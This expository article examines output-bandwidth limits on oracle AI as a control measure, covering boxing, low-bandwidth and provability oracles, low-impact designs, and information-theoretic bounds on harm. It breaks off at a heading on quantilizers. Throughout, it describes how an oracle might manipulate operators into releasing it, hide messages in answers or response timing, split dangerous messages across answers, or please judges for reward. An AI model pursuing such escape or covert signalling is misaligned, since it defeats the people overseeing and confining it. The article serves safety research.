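# Output bandwidth as a limit on an AI system's influence over the world

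## What does it mean to limit what an AI system can output?

Limiting what an AI system can output is one proposed way to use a system that nobody fully trusts. In its simplest form, the claim is that a system that can emit only a few bits of information can do only limited damage, regardless of its knowledge or aims. For example, suppose a computer can solve problems no person can solve, but its only link to the outside is a lamp that shows green for yes and red for no. It cannot send an email, write a program or plead with its operators, so it is hard to see how it could do much harm.

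The idea of limiting an AI's output grew out of work on *oracles*, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as AIs that can act on the world only by answering questions. An oracle has no robot arm, bank account or network connection of its own, so it can affect the world only through people who receive its answers. *Boxing* means confining a system so that it can affect the world only through a channel its designers have chosen. The measures listed in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) include physical confinement and a simulated world in which the designers run the system and watch it.

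A system's *output channel* is every route by which its computation can affect anything outside it, and its *declared channel* is the route its designers intend. A perfect box leaves only the declared channel, which carries the system's answers. Even then, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a sufficiently skilled system could use its answers to trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes a way of blocking every route except the message itself, but says the message "can still be very dangerous". A limit on output is meant to address this remaining danger by narrowing the declared channel after the other routes have been closed.

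That route runs from a *sender*, the system that emits a message, to a *receiver*, the person, machine or institution that acts on it. The operator watching the lamp is a receiver, and so is a trading program that buys or sells when the lamp changes colour.

### Counting bits

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Two such choices distinguish four messages, three distinguish eight, and n of them distinguish 2^n, so ten bits are enough to pick out one message among 1,024. Conversely, a message chosen from M possibilities carries log₂ M bits, which is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to M.

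| Output | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One chess move | about 35 | 5.1 |
| A probability in whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 |
| One side's moves in a 40-move chess game | about 10^62 | 205 |
| A protein of 300 residues | about 10^390 | 1,297 |
| A page of text | about 10^4294 | 14,265 |

Some of these figures rest on assumptions. The number of legal moves in a chess position varies widely, and a typical position has roughly 35. A protein is a chain of residues, each one of 20 standard amino acids, which gives 4.32 bits per residue. The page has 3,000 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space. Most strings of letters are gibberish and most chains of amino acids are useless, so fewer messages are worth sending than the table suggests.

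The counts are also upper limits, because they assume the receiver has no idea beforehand which message will come. An operator who is already 90% sure the lamp will show green learns 0.15 bits when it does and 3.3 bits when it shows red. On average, that operator gets 0.47 bits per answer from a channel that could carry 1 bit.

The table does not account for the receiver's knowledge and resources. Spelling out a page of text takes about 14,000 bits, but if the receiver already has 1,024 printed pages, ten bits are enough to specify which one to read. Similarly, the 1,297 bits of the protein sequence identify a molecule only to someone who knows what the letters stand for, and they matter only if that person can have it made. A bit count therefore measures how finely the sender can choose among messages, but the effect of a message depends on what the receiver already knows and can do with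 it.

*Bandwidth* is the number of bits a channel can carry, either per answer or per unit of time, and any stated limit has to specify which. The lamp carries one bit per answer. If its operators ask a question every second, it carries 1,297 bits in under 22 minutes, enough to specify the protein in the table. It can carry a full page of text in about four hours.

### Where the harm would come from

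"Limited damage" can mean several things, because an AI system's output can cause damage in at least three ways. The system may have aims of its own and choose its answer to serve them. A person may use an honest and correct answer to hurt others. Or somebody may act on an answer that is honest but wrong.

Most work on oracles has concentrated on the system's own aims. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement and at least one of its available outputs would eventually lead to its release. The oracle will pick that output, so the designers' best hope is to make it unavailable. A bit limit has the most obvious appeal here, because it leaves an oracle looking for a harmful message with fewer messages to choose from, and perhaps none that would work.

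People can misuse an AI system even if it has no bad goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, that he had turned to safety research because intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether those goals belong to people or to the AI. His proposal deals mainly with the AI's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that pursues no goals. One part builds theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. They accept that people could still misuse such a system. Someone could ask it how to build a dangerous new weapon, act on the answer, report what happened and ask again. The person and the system together would then behave much like an agent.

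It can also be unclear who is misusing an AI system. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a user who appears to be defending against an attack and gets advice from the AI that is good enough to sabotage the attacker. A cap on the length of answers would reduce what such a user gets from each question. But in cases of misuse the user chooses the questions, and a user who knows the subject will ask the ones for which a short answer is most useful.

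Limiting an AI system to short outputs gives almost no protection against honest error, and a tighter limit can make the problem worse. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will carry a certain load, gets a mistaken one-bit "yes", and the bridge collapses. A longer answer would not have made the collapse any worse, and it might have helped to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues want both parts of their system to work with explicit uncertainty, to guard against over-confident predictions. A probability in whole per cent can express that uncertainty, but a lamp with two colours would show green for both "yes, at 55%" and "yes, at 99.9%".

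### Kind, length and total

Limiting an AI system's output can mean restricting the kind of output, for example by allowing the system to emit only chess moves. It can also mean restricting the length of each output, or the total amount the system emits over its whole period of use.

An AI system's output can be limited in kind but not in length, or the reverse. A program that designs proteins produces only one kind of output, but a single answer can be more than a thousand bits long. A 24-bit cap with no rule about kind allows any five-letter string, which could be a name, a password or the word "flood". Some designs impose both limits, such as the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that its designers fixed in advance.

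A limit on the kind of output also has a weakness, because the kind depends partly on the receiver. In a comment on the online announcement of the Scientist AI paper, one reader remarked that it would be easy to train a system that merely classifies chess moves by quality. The same model is a classifier or a player depending on how people label its output. Similarly, one office can file a number as a risk estimate while another treats it as an instruction to refuse a loan.

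The limit on total output is the easiest to forget. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two 5-bit messages could give the answer. But someone who reads them together has received one 10-bit message, and nobody has checked messages of that length. Even if each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe on its own, some of the 1,024 possible pairs may not be.

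An AI's influence can also build up over time in a way that the total number of bits it outputs does not measure. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) argues that safety has to hold over a whole relationship, while a person's freedom to ignore advice belongs to a single exchange. He is disputing the common-sense view that this freedom makes an AI safe if it can only give advice. In his model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time, and the adviser's messages can raise that fraction. An adviser rewarded for the user's approval may then benefit from sending slightly less useful messages that build dependence, because a dependent user approves more readily later.

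Oberman's smallest example gives the adviser a choice of three messages in each round, or about 1.6 bits. With the values he picks, the best policy never builds dependence in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. The exact threshold means little because it changes with those values, and Oberman calls his rule for how reliance grows a caricature. Still, the model makes it plausible that every message could pass a check while the adviser's influence over the user kept growing. A limit on the total number of bits would limit this only indirectly, by shortening the relationship.

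### Narrow systems as an alternative to general ones

These distinctions bear on a proposal to build systems that surpass people in one field and hold off from building systems that surpass them in everything. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and calls for an end to attempts to combine all three. He instead wants "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three and its makers can control it to a degree that matches its capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same three properties, gives protein folding as an example of a narrow domain in which a system can be highly intelligent, and reports that many tools already exist for limiting each property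 in systems that perform safety-critical functions.

Specialised systems also have support outside the safety debate. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human-like general intelligence is a flawed concept for describing where AI is going. If they are right, developers may build many narrow superhuman systems even if no one asks for them for safety reasons.

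Narrow knowledge and narrow output are separate properties, so a small output, such as a move, a folded shape or a probability, is not necessarily what makes such systems safe. The computer behind the lamp could have unlimited knowledge and still emit one bit per answer, while a protein-design system could have no knowledge outside its field and emit 1,297 bits. Bengio and colleagues list narrowing a system's knowledge and reducing the scope of its actions as separate ways to reduce risk.

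Some reasons for trusting narrow systems have little to do with output size. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to the conditions under which people build them: bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs, and earlier work in the same field. All of these conditions could hold for a tool that produces long answers, but few would hold for a general system restricted to one-word replies, and its operators would have to rely on the restriction alone.

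Advocates of narrow tools don't claim that narrowness alone makes a system safe. The website for Aguirre's essay, Keep The Future Human, says that a tool is not inherently safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* adds that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in a single-field oracle to manipulate the person using it. The risk also depends heavily on the field. Programs that play Go and programs that design proteins are both narrow, but a Go move affects only the game, while a laboratory can turn a protein sequence into a substance.

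## How were oracle designs meant to be made safe by short answers?

The first proposals for oracles used short answers to slow down a manipulative system. Later designs used them to make it impossible for the system to give harmful answers. This is more ambitious because someone must be able to tell in advance which answers are harmful.

### From delay to exclusion

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, analyses a range of methods for controlling an oracle. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the same ground, and his chief worry there is persuasion. He cites informal experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk people into releasing him. They stood to gain $10 if they refused, yet Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. Five conversations are thin evidence,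 but Armstrong uses them only to show that argument alone can get an AI released, and he expects a superintelligent oracle to argue far better than a person.

One of Armstrong's remedies is to limit the oracle's output. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. Armstrong classes this as *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, as opposed to *motivational control*, which shapes what it aims at. Capability limits are attractive because they should still work if the designers got the system's goals wrong.

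Armstrong acknowledges that every further answer, and every extra option within an answer, gives the oracle another chance to pass on a hidden message. A probability to three figures carries about 10 bits, compared with 1.6 for the three-way answer. He notes that the richer answer may still be better, because the operators then have fewer follow-up questions to ask. Limiting the length of answers also doesn't stop an oracle from using their plain content to push human development in a direction of its choosing. The limit only delays the danger, and the delay gets shorter as operators ask more questions.

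Armstrong nevertheless thought oracles worth pursuing, partly because people with opposed values could agree on what makes one safe. Libertarians and communists would want to build different values into a machine that acts by itself, but both could accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. Their agreement would be only partial, because an accurate answer can itself be dangerous, as Armstrong concedes in passing.

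### The low-bandwidth oracle, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the limit on output into a formal design, one of two in their paper. The other, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as an agent that maximises reward in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice in which each action leads to a new state and may bring a reward. A question puts the oracle in a starting state, where it chooses one output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The ordinary outputs end the episode, and e is the escape message, which the oracle prefers to all of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this pessimistic assumption because nobody knows how capable future systems will be or how easily answers can manipulate people, and a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

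The assumption is pessimistic about the oracle but optimistic about everything else. It treats the box as perfect and escape as the only bad outcome. The model therefore leaves out cases where a user does harm with a correct answer, or where an answer causes damage while the oracle stays in the box.

The designers next write a list L of allowed answers that excludes e. In the extreme version, the operators ask a single question and allow only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would free the oracle.

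Safety now depends on L containing no version of the escape message e, which cannot be determined from the words alone. "Yes" is harmless as an answer to "Is this number prime?", but it is the escape message if the question is "Should we connect you to the internet?" and the operators intend to follow the advice. Someone therefore has to check each answer together with the question and what the receiver will do next.

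People can make this check if they write the list by hand, at least for one entry at a time. A handwritten list also keeps the oracle from introducing a new plan. But the reviewers have less foresight than the system choosing from the list. A hundred funding proposals may all look harmless to them even though funding one would lead, years later, to a laboratory that releases the oracle.

A hand-written list doesn't work for questions that need more general answers. For those, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the size of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing every shorter message without inspecting it. If K is 24 bits, this allows almost 16.8 million messages, which would take 194 days to read at one per second without a break.

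Nobody will read everything on the list L, so safety depends on the estimate of K. To get K right, people have to know the way to cause harm that takes the fewest bits, and a superintelligent oracle would be much better at that problem than they are. They cannot ask the oracle, because it would gain from overstating K. If the estimate is too high by even a few bits, L may contain an escape message, and by the opening assumption the oracle will find and send it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that designers who are unsure of K may have to settle for a much smaller list than they would like.

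The oracle's reward has to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle aims only at the reward for its next output. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each safe alone. Armstrong's earlier paper had looser versions of this idea, such as resetting the oracle after each run or making it discount future rewards steeply.

This step assumes that designers can build a system whose aims stop at the end of the episode. Training it on episodic rewards may not be enough, because a system with longer-term aims could collect the same rewards while it waited for an opportunity. The step also assumes that the outcome is known before the episode ends. A question about next week's share prices needs a week-long episode, but one about the effects of a school reform might need a ten-year episode, during which the oracle would have a reason to influence events.

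**A worked example.** Suppose L is a list of companies on a stock exchange, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, the operators act on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle receives

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company reached. With 11 companies, the best performer earns the oracle 1, the third best earns 0.8 and the worst earns 0. The choice carries about 3.5 bits. The operators need not even state the question, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out from the list what they are after. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore think the design could serve goals that people can recognise but cannot define.

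The example has a complication that they discuss themselves. Investors who see the oracle's choice may buy the shares and drive up the price, so that the answer helps to make itself true. The safest questions are those whose outcome does not depend on anyone knowing the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept questions that are *top answer preserving*, where the oracle's answer may affect the outcome but does not change which answer is best. To define this they add a blank answer ∅ to the list and require that

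argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L.

The left side is the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle leaves its answer blank, and the right side is the one with the highest expected reward when the oracle is free to answer. A small investor's private question about large companies would probably meet the condition, but a famous oracle's public tip about a thinly traded share probably would not. With the worst questions, the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. So people have to vet the questions as well as the answers, which requires some idea of how the world will react.

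Some questions have no obvious right answer even afterwards, such as which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the oracle's choice and a project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Judges can assess this entirely subjectively, which makes the design much more widely useful but also gives the oracle a reason to please them. A project that looks impressive when the judges meet would bring the oracle a higher reward than one that succeeds a decade later.

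Restricting an oracle to a list of answers also rules out much of what people might want from a superintelligent system. The best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* had it report what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. A low-bandwidth oracle cannot supply that work because it can only select from options that people have already listed.

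### An oracle that reports whether a proof exists

The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle sends its answers to a machine so that people don't have to judge them. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. The operators choose a theorem in advance, and the boxed system searches for a proof of it in ZF. If it finds one, a simple program called a verifier checks whether each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. The verifier outputs a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 otherwise. The operators then destroy the verifier, and nobody reads the proof.

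A proof can be millions of bits long and could hide almost any message, but the verifier passes none of it on. The verifier also makes the output more trustworthy than that of a plain yes-or-no oracle, which can lie with either answer. If the verifier works correctly, the provability oracle cannot output a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can still withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 does not show that the theorem is false, or even that it is unprovable. The operators could then ask the system about the theorem's negation, but it could withhold that proof too, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

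The design still needs a secure box and a sound verifier. A bug in the verifier might let a specially written "proof" take control of it. The system's response time could also carry information, so the operators would have to release every result at a fixed time.

Even if all this works, the objection is that the resulting system would be of little use. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work with many pages on AI alignment, grants that such a system might safely report that a theorem has a proof, but its summary adds that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". This severe standard comes from the view that a safe AI system is worth building mainly if it can protect people from the unsafe systems that others will build later.

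The argument for the objection is that AI safety researchers rarely have an exact theorem whose truth would settle what they need to know. Most of their effort goes into working out what to prove, so a machine that certifies finished statements would save them little work. They could let the oracle suggest theorems, or let it sketch a design for a safe AI and prove something about it. But that would give the oracle a wide output channel again, and its output would directly influence the design of future AI systems.

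One reply is that the oracle could advance mathematics more than people would in two centuries, which would be valuable in itself. Defenders of the objection can accept this but answer that many useful technologies don't make dangerous AI any less dangerous.

The record up to 2026 supports the reply as a claim about mathematics. By then, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and they wrote some of the proofs in formal languages that a program can check. But they output whole proofs for people to read. Mathematicians value a proof largely for its ideas, which they can reuse elsewhere, and the provability oracle's verifier would discard those ideas. The record therefore shows how much a mathematical AI can contribute, but not that much of the benefit would remain if its output were limited to one bit. The original objection also still stands, because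 advances in mathematics have not supplied the theorems that would make powerful AI safe.

An oracle limited to short answers may be useful for proving theorems about software. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay point out that people already use theorem provers to verify critical software and hardware, and suggest that mathematical oracles could help to prove that parts of an AI system work correctly. Even a single bit can be very useful here, because an engineer who has a precise statement of what a program must do may only need to know that the program meets it. But someone still has to write that statement, which is feasible for "this program never reads outside its memory" and far beyond anyone at present for "this system will not manipulate its users".

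### Limiting the effect of an answer

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took another route in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They leave the length of the output open and try to build a system that aims to change as little as possible. It maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at its task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. To measure change, they compare the world in which the AI is on with the world in which it never came on. They suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the second world is a real possibility. R could then compare the two worlds across billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system that seized power could hardly avoid disturbing some of them.

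A useful answer also changes the world, so a strict penalty on impact would forbid it. Designers might gradually lower the penalty's weight, μ, until the system did something helpful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the system might do nothing through a million reductions and then go straight from useless to dangerous at the next one, so they look for narrow exemptions from the penalty instead. The simplest exempts the message itself, but then the penalty doesn't limit any harm the message could do.

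A second exemption covers one specific result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device makes the choice if the AI is off. The operators later announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others, which a random choice would do one time in a thousand. The AI must then keep the world in which its advice succeeded close to the world in which a random choice succeeded. It can only recommend a stock that the random device might have chosen, but it can pick the best one far more reliably.

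The third proposal splits the answer between two systems. In its example, people need to aim a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is an enormous change. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice to compute the laser's x-coordinate and Bob to compute the y-coordinate. Alice's goals concern only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser will miss without a y-coordinate, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing, and Alice gives it. Bob does the same with the roles reversed. In fact both are almost certain to be on, so the operators can combine the two coordinates and hit the asteroid.

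This design addresses the worry that two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Neither system gains from planting its half, because each gives no weight to the worlds in which the other half would arrive. The protection comes entirely from the systems' goals and doesn't depend on the number of bits.

The goals also make the design fragile. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and notice each other, each has to act as though the other were off while seeing that it is on, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the robots' behaviour becomes undefined. The AI also calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates, so a badly specified system might reduce the penalty by changing how it makes those estimates. The low-impact design requires people to define a harmless change and build a system that keeps to the definition, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle requires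 them to know which messages are harmful.

### What makes an answer useful also makes it dangerous

The laser example shows why safety and usefulness are hard to separate. If each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, the two together carry about 20 bits. Because a powerful laser acts on those bits, they can save the Earth, but a different 20 bits could destroy something else. If the designers cut each coordinate to 3 bits, a malicious system could aim at only 64 places, but an honest one would probably miss the asteroid.

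Misuse makes it even harder to separate safe answers from dangerous ones. An oracle might search a 10,000-line program for its most serious flaw and answer with a line number and one of four types of error. That allows 40,000 possible answers, or about 15.3 bits, all of which may be useless to an oracle that is trying to escape. But the correct answer would help an attacker as much as it would help an engineer repairing the program. Checking the list of possible answers would not prevent this, because whether an answer is dangerous depends on who reads it.

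Making an oracle safer does not always make it equally less useful. The provability oracle's verifier removes one way of lying, and the operators still get everything they wanted from the yes-or-no answer. But most questions people would like to ask an oracle, such as which drug to test first, have no such verifier. If the designers shorten the list of drugs for safety, they may remove the one that works.

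## What does a limit of n bits prove about the chance of harm?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if every message on its list is safe. People may be unable to verify this but still be confident that any one message, sent without knowledge of its effects, would almost certainly do no harm. That confidence is enough to put a limit on the chance of harm, because the number of messages limits how much a well-informed sender can raise that chance by choosing among them.

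### The bound and its proof

Let the circumstances be everything that affects what a message will lead to, including facts that the oracle knows and its operators don't. Imagine replacing the oracle with a machine that is stuck on one message and emits it whatever the circumstances. Suppose that, for each of the 2^n possible messages, a machine stuck on that message would cause harm with probability at most b. Now put the oracle back. It may know the circumstances perfectly and want to do harm, but

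P(the oracle's message leads to harm) ≤ 2^n × b.

However clever the oracle is, it can do harm only if at least one of the 2^n possible messages is harmful. Its chance of doing harm is therefore at most the chance that such a message exists. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here there are 2^n events, one for each message being harmful, and each has a probability of at most b, so the sum is at most 2^n × b.

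The theorem comes from statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) is about analysts who look at a dataset and then use what they saw to choose another analysis of the same data. The later analysis may reflect accidents of that dataset rather than the wider population. Suppose any analysis fixed in advance would mislead with probability at most β, and the first look at the data can have only M different results. Then the analysis chosen afterwards misleads with probability at most M × β. The paper uses this bound to let analysts check their results repeatedly against held-back data, by keeping the answers they receive short.

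They don't discuss oracles, so the version above is an application of their theorem, not their own claim. The mathematics is the same, with the circumstances in place of the dataset and the oracle in place of the first look, because their proof doesn't depend on how the dataset arose or how the first step picks its output.

The bound can be exact. Suppose a mine lies in one of a billion shipping lanes, each equally likely, and an oracle tells a ship which of 1,024 lanes to take. A message fixed in advance sinks the ship with probability one in a billion. An oracle that knows where the mine is can sink the ship if and only if the mine lies in one of those 1,024 lanes, which has probability 1,024 in a billion.

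In other cases the bound overstates the risk. If the mine could only be at the harbour mouth, where every lane begins, then all 1,024 messages would be harmful in the same circumstances. Knowing where the mine was wouldn't help the oracle, and the risk would stay at b.

### Working the numbers

The table gives the bound for several kinds of output if b is one in a billion. The last column shows how small b would have to be to keep the chance of harm to one in a million.

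| Output | Possible messages | Highest chance of harm if b is one in a billion | b needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | one in 500 million | one in 2 million |
| One chess move | about 35 | one in 29 million | one in 35 million |
| A probability in whole per cent | 101 | one in 10 million | one in 101 million |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about one in a million | about one in a billion |
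| 20 bits | about 1 million | about one in 950 | about one in a trillion |
| 30 bits | about 1.07 billion | no limit | about one in 10^15 |
| A protein of 300 residues | about 10^390 | no limit | about one in 10^396 |

At 30 bits the product is 1.07. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound no longer limits the chance of harm, though that chance could still be low. Making b ten times smaller allows about 3.3 more bits for the same bound, so even much greater confidence about single messages permits only slightly longer answers.

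This requirement can't be met for a protein, because nobody could be sure to one part in 10^396 that a laboratory would do no harm by making and using whatever sequence it received. Some proteins are poisonous in nearly all circumstances, so the true value of b is far higher than that. Any argument that a protein-design system is safe must therefore rely on something other than the length of its output.

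The bound fails if n is the average information a message carries, so it can't be extended to longer messages that carry little information on average. Suppose an oracle can send any of 2^30 messages, exactly one of which is harmful, and each is equally likely to be the harmful one. The oracle sends one fixed message 999 times in 1,000 and the harmful one the rest of the time. Its messages then carry about 0.04 bits on average. With 0.04 in place of n, the bound would give a risk of about one in a billion, but the true risk is about one in a thousand.

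Dwork and colleagues make the same point about *mutual information*, the standard measure of this average. Keeping it low doesn't guarantee that bad events stay very rare. For that they need a stricter condition, such as that no output makes any dataset more than 2^k times as likely as it was beforehand. Bad events then become at most 2^k times as likely. A rare but very informative message breaks this condition even if it hardly affects the average.

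### What n bits can add to a misuser's chances

The bound so far concerns a sender that wants to do harm. In misuse, the sender may be honest, but the recipient wants to do harm and will use the answer as well as possible. A matching theorem comes from *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a program's output reveals about secret data.

Suppose a thief can open only one of 1,024 lockers, one of which holds £1 million. With no information, the thief has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success and an expected gain of about £977. Each bit of information about the money's location can at most double that expected gain. A 3-bit message can narrow the search to 128 lockers and raise the expected gain to about £7,800, and a 10-bit message can identify the locker and raise it to £1 million.

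The same limit applies well beyond guessing games. A message of n bits multiplies a person's best expected gain by at most 2^n whenever that gain depends on the person's chosen action and a secret, and is never negative. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, sets out the two results behind this. The first is the "miracle" theorem of Alvim and colleagues, which shows that however these gains are assigned, a channel leaks no more than its maximum for someone who simply tries to name the secret. The second is that when a system's inputs fully determine its output, this maximum is the logarithm of the number of outputs the observer could see.

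The combined result has a short, direct proof. Suppose the thief never sees the message, but picks one of the 2^n possible messages at random and acts as if it had arrived. The thief picks the right one with probability 1/2^n, and then does exactly as well as with the real message. Otherwise, the thief gains zero or more. The thief's expected gain without the message is therefore at least 1/2^n of the expected gain with it, so the message can multiply the expected gain by at most 2^n.

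*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) uses a framework in which the observer can have any set of choices. The action need not be a guess at the whole secret, so the gain can reward a near miss or a useful part of the answer. The paper is mainly about leaks about secrets that a program never mentions. For example, someone who uses one password for Facebook and Twitter may lose both accounts when a program leaks something about one of them. The paper shows that designers can limit such leaks without knowing what the other secrets are. This is an advantage for an oracle, because its operators can't list everything that a user might infer from an answer.

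*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) derives a similar limit in a different way, using gains that depend on how much probability the observer gave to the truth. Its formula also covers channels with random errors. It finds the highest probability with which any input would produce each possible output, then adds these probabilities up. An error-free lamp gives 1 + 1 = 2, the usual factor for one bit. If a random device makes the lamp show the wrong colour one time in four, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. This sum can replace 2^n in the bound on a harmful sender if the sender can't influence the device. But using noise as protection would make the lamp much less useful, since an honest user would also get the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

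The theorem limits the chance of harm only on average, over all the messages that might arrive, and one lucky message can raise it much more. If the thief asks whether the money is in locker 7, a "yes" raises the chance of success from one in 1,024 to certainty, while a "no" barely raises it. Averaged over both answers, the chance exactly doubles, as the theorem allows, but that average does not protect the owner if the answer is "yes". Kurri and colleagues therefore use a separate measure for the most revealing single output.

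The condition that gains are never negative also matters, because real crimes carry a risk of punishment. Suppose opening a wrong locker costs the thief a £5,000 fine. With no information, trying would lose about £4,000 on average, so the thief stays at home and gains nothing. After a 3-bit tip, trying is worth about £2,850 on average, which can't be expressed as a finite multiple of zero. Adding £5,000 to every outcome removes the negative values and makes the theorem apply again, but its limit on the tip's value is then £35,000. A few bits can therefore make a crime worth attempting when it wasn't before, and a limit on how much they multiply chances doesn't capture this effect.

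The last difficulty is that the theorem's baseline is the best the person could have done without the message, including by acting on a message drawn at random. Real people often do much worse than that, because it hasn't occurred to them to try or they have dismissed the right approach, so their chance of success can rise by more than a factor of 2^n. How much that factor matters also depends on the starting chance. Three bits could make success certain for an expert who starts with a chance of one in eight. Ten bits would be of almost no use to someone who has to find a specific 1,297-bit sequence without any clues. Where real attackers fall between these extremes depends on what information they lack.

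### What the bound takes for granted

The proof of the bound on a harmful sender is short enough that it probably contains no error, so doubts about the guarantee have to be about n and b.

The number of possible messages has to include every difference the receiver could notice. An oracle that can answer "yes", answer "no" or stay silent has three messages. If its operators can also tell in which of eight seconds an answer arrived, the timing may add 3 bits and make the bound eight times weaker. When the receiver gets many answers, n is the total number of bits in all of them.

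The value of b has to describe how the receiver really behaves. An oracle's operators don't ignore its answers, so the right test is a lamp that is stuck on red without their knowledge, so that they respond to it as they would to a considered answer. If they knew the lamp was stuck, they would soon ignore it, and it would be harmless. If the operators come to trust the oracle more after a run of good answers, b may rise even though the list of messages stays the same.

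This is why a single message that triggers a harmful action can make the bound useless. Suppose the operators of a dam open the floodgates whenever the lamp shows red. A lamp stuck on red would flood the valley, so b is close to 1 and the bound allows any probability of harm, even though the channel carries only one bit.

For longer lists, adding up each message's chance of causing harm gives a more useful bound than multiplying the worst chance by 2^n. If 1,023 messages each have a chance of one in a billion and the remaining one has a chance of one in a hundred, the multiplied bound is above 10, which is useless for a probability. The sum is just over one in a hundred. Removing the one bad message reduces the sum to about one in a million, so a reviewer who finds and removes a dangerous message lowers the risk far more than one who only shortens the list.

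Adding up the chances also shows how strong the assumption of a small b is. If each of 1,024 messages has a one in a billion chance of being harmful, then in all but about one in a million circumstances the list contains no harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the opposite assumption, that some available output would free the oracle. If that were true in all circumstances, the separate chances would sum to at least 1, and the union bound would not limit the chance of harm until someone removed those outputs. The union bound therefore helps only people who have grounds to think that this worst case is rare.

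Such grounds are easier to find than one might expect, because b concerns a machine stuck on one message, so nobody has to predict what a superintelligent system would devise. A fixed message can do harm only by accident, and people have long experience of accidents. For example, an investor who puts a small sum into a randomly chosen large company has a fair idea of what can go wrong. The oracle's intelligence affects the calculation only through the factor 2^n.

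However, the operators can't establish a b of one in a billion by testing when the harm is a rare disaster. As a statistical rule of thumb, N trials without an accident support, with 95% confidence, a risk of no more than about 3/N. The operators would therefore need about three billion harmless trials of each message, under the same conditions as real use. Since they can't run these trials, their value of b has to come from an argument about how the receiver works. The chance that this argument is wrong may well exceed one in a billion, and the operators need a new argument for each question.

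People also have to decide which harms to count. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, whatever the oracle emits. If the flood counts as harm, b is at least 1%, so at 7 bits the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The sensible rule is to count only harm that would not have happened if the oracle had stayed silent. This rule works for effects over a week or a year, but it is much harder to apply over a century, because any message that changes what people do may also change which accidents and wars happen later.

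### Quantilizers: limiting selection instead of length

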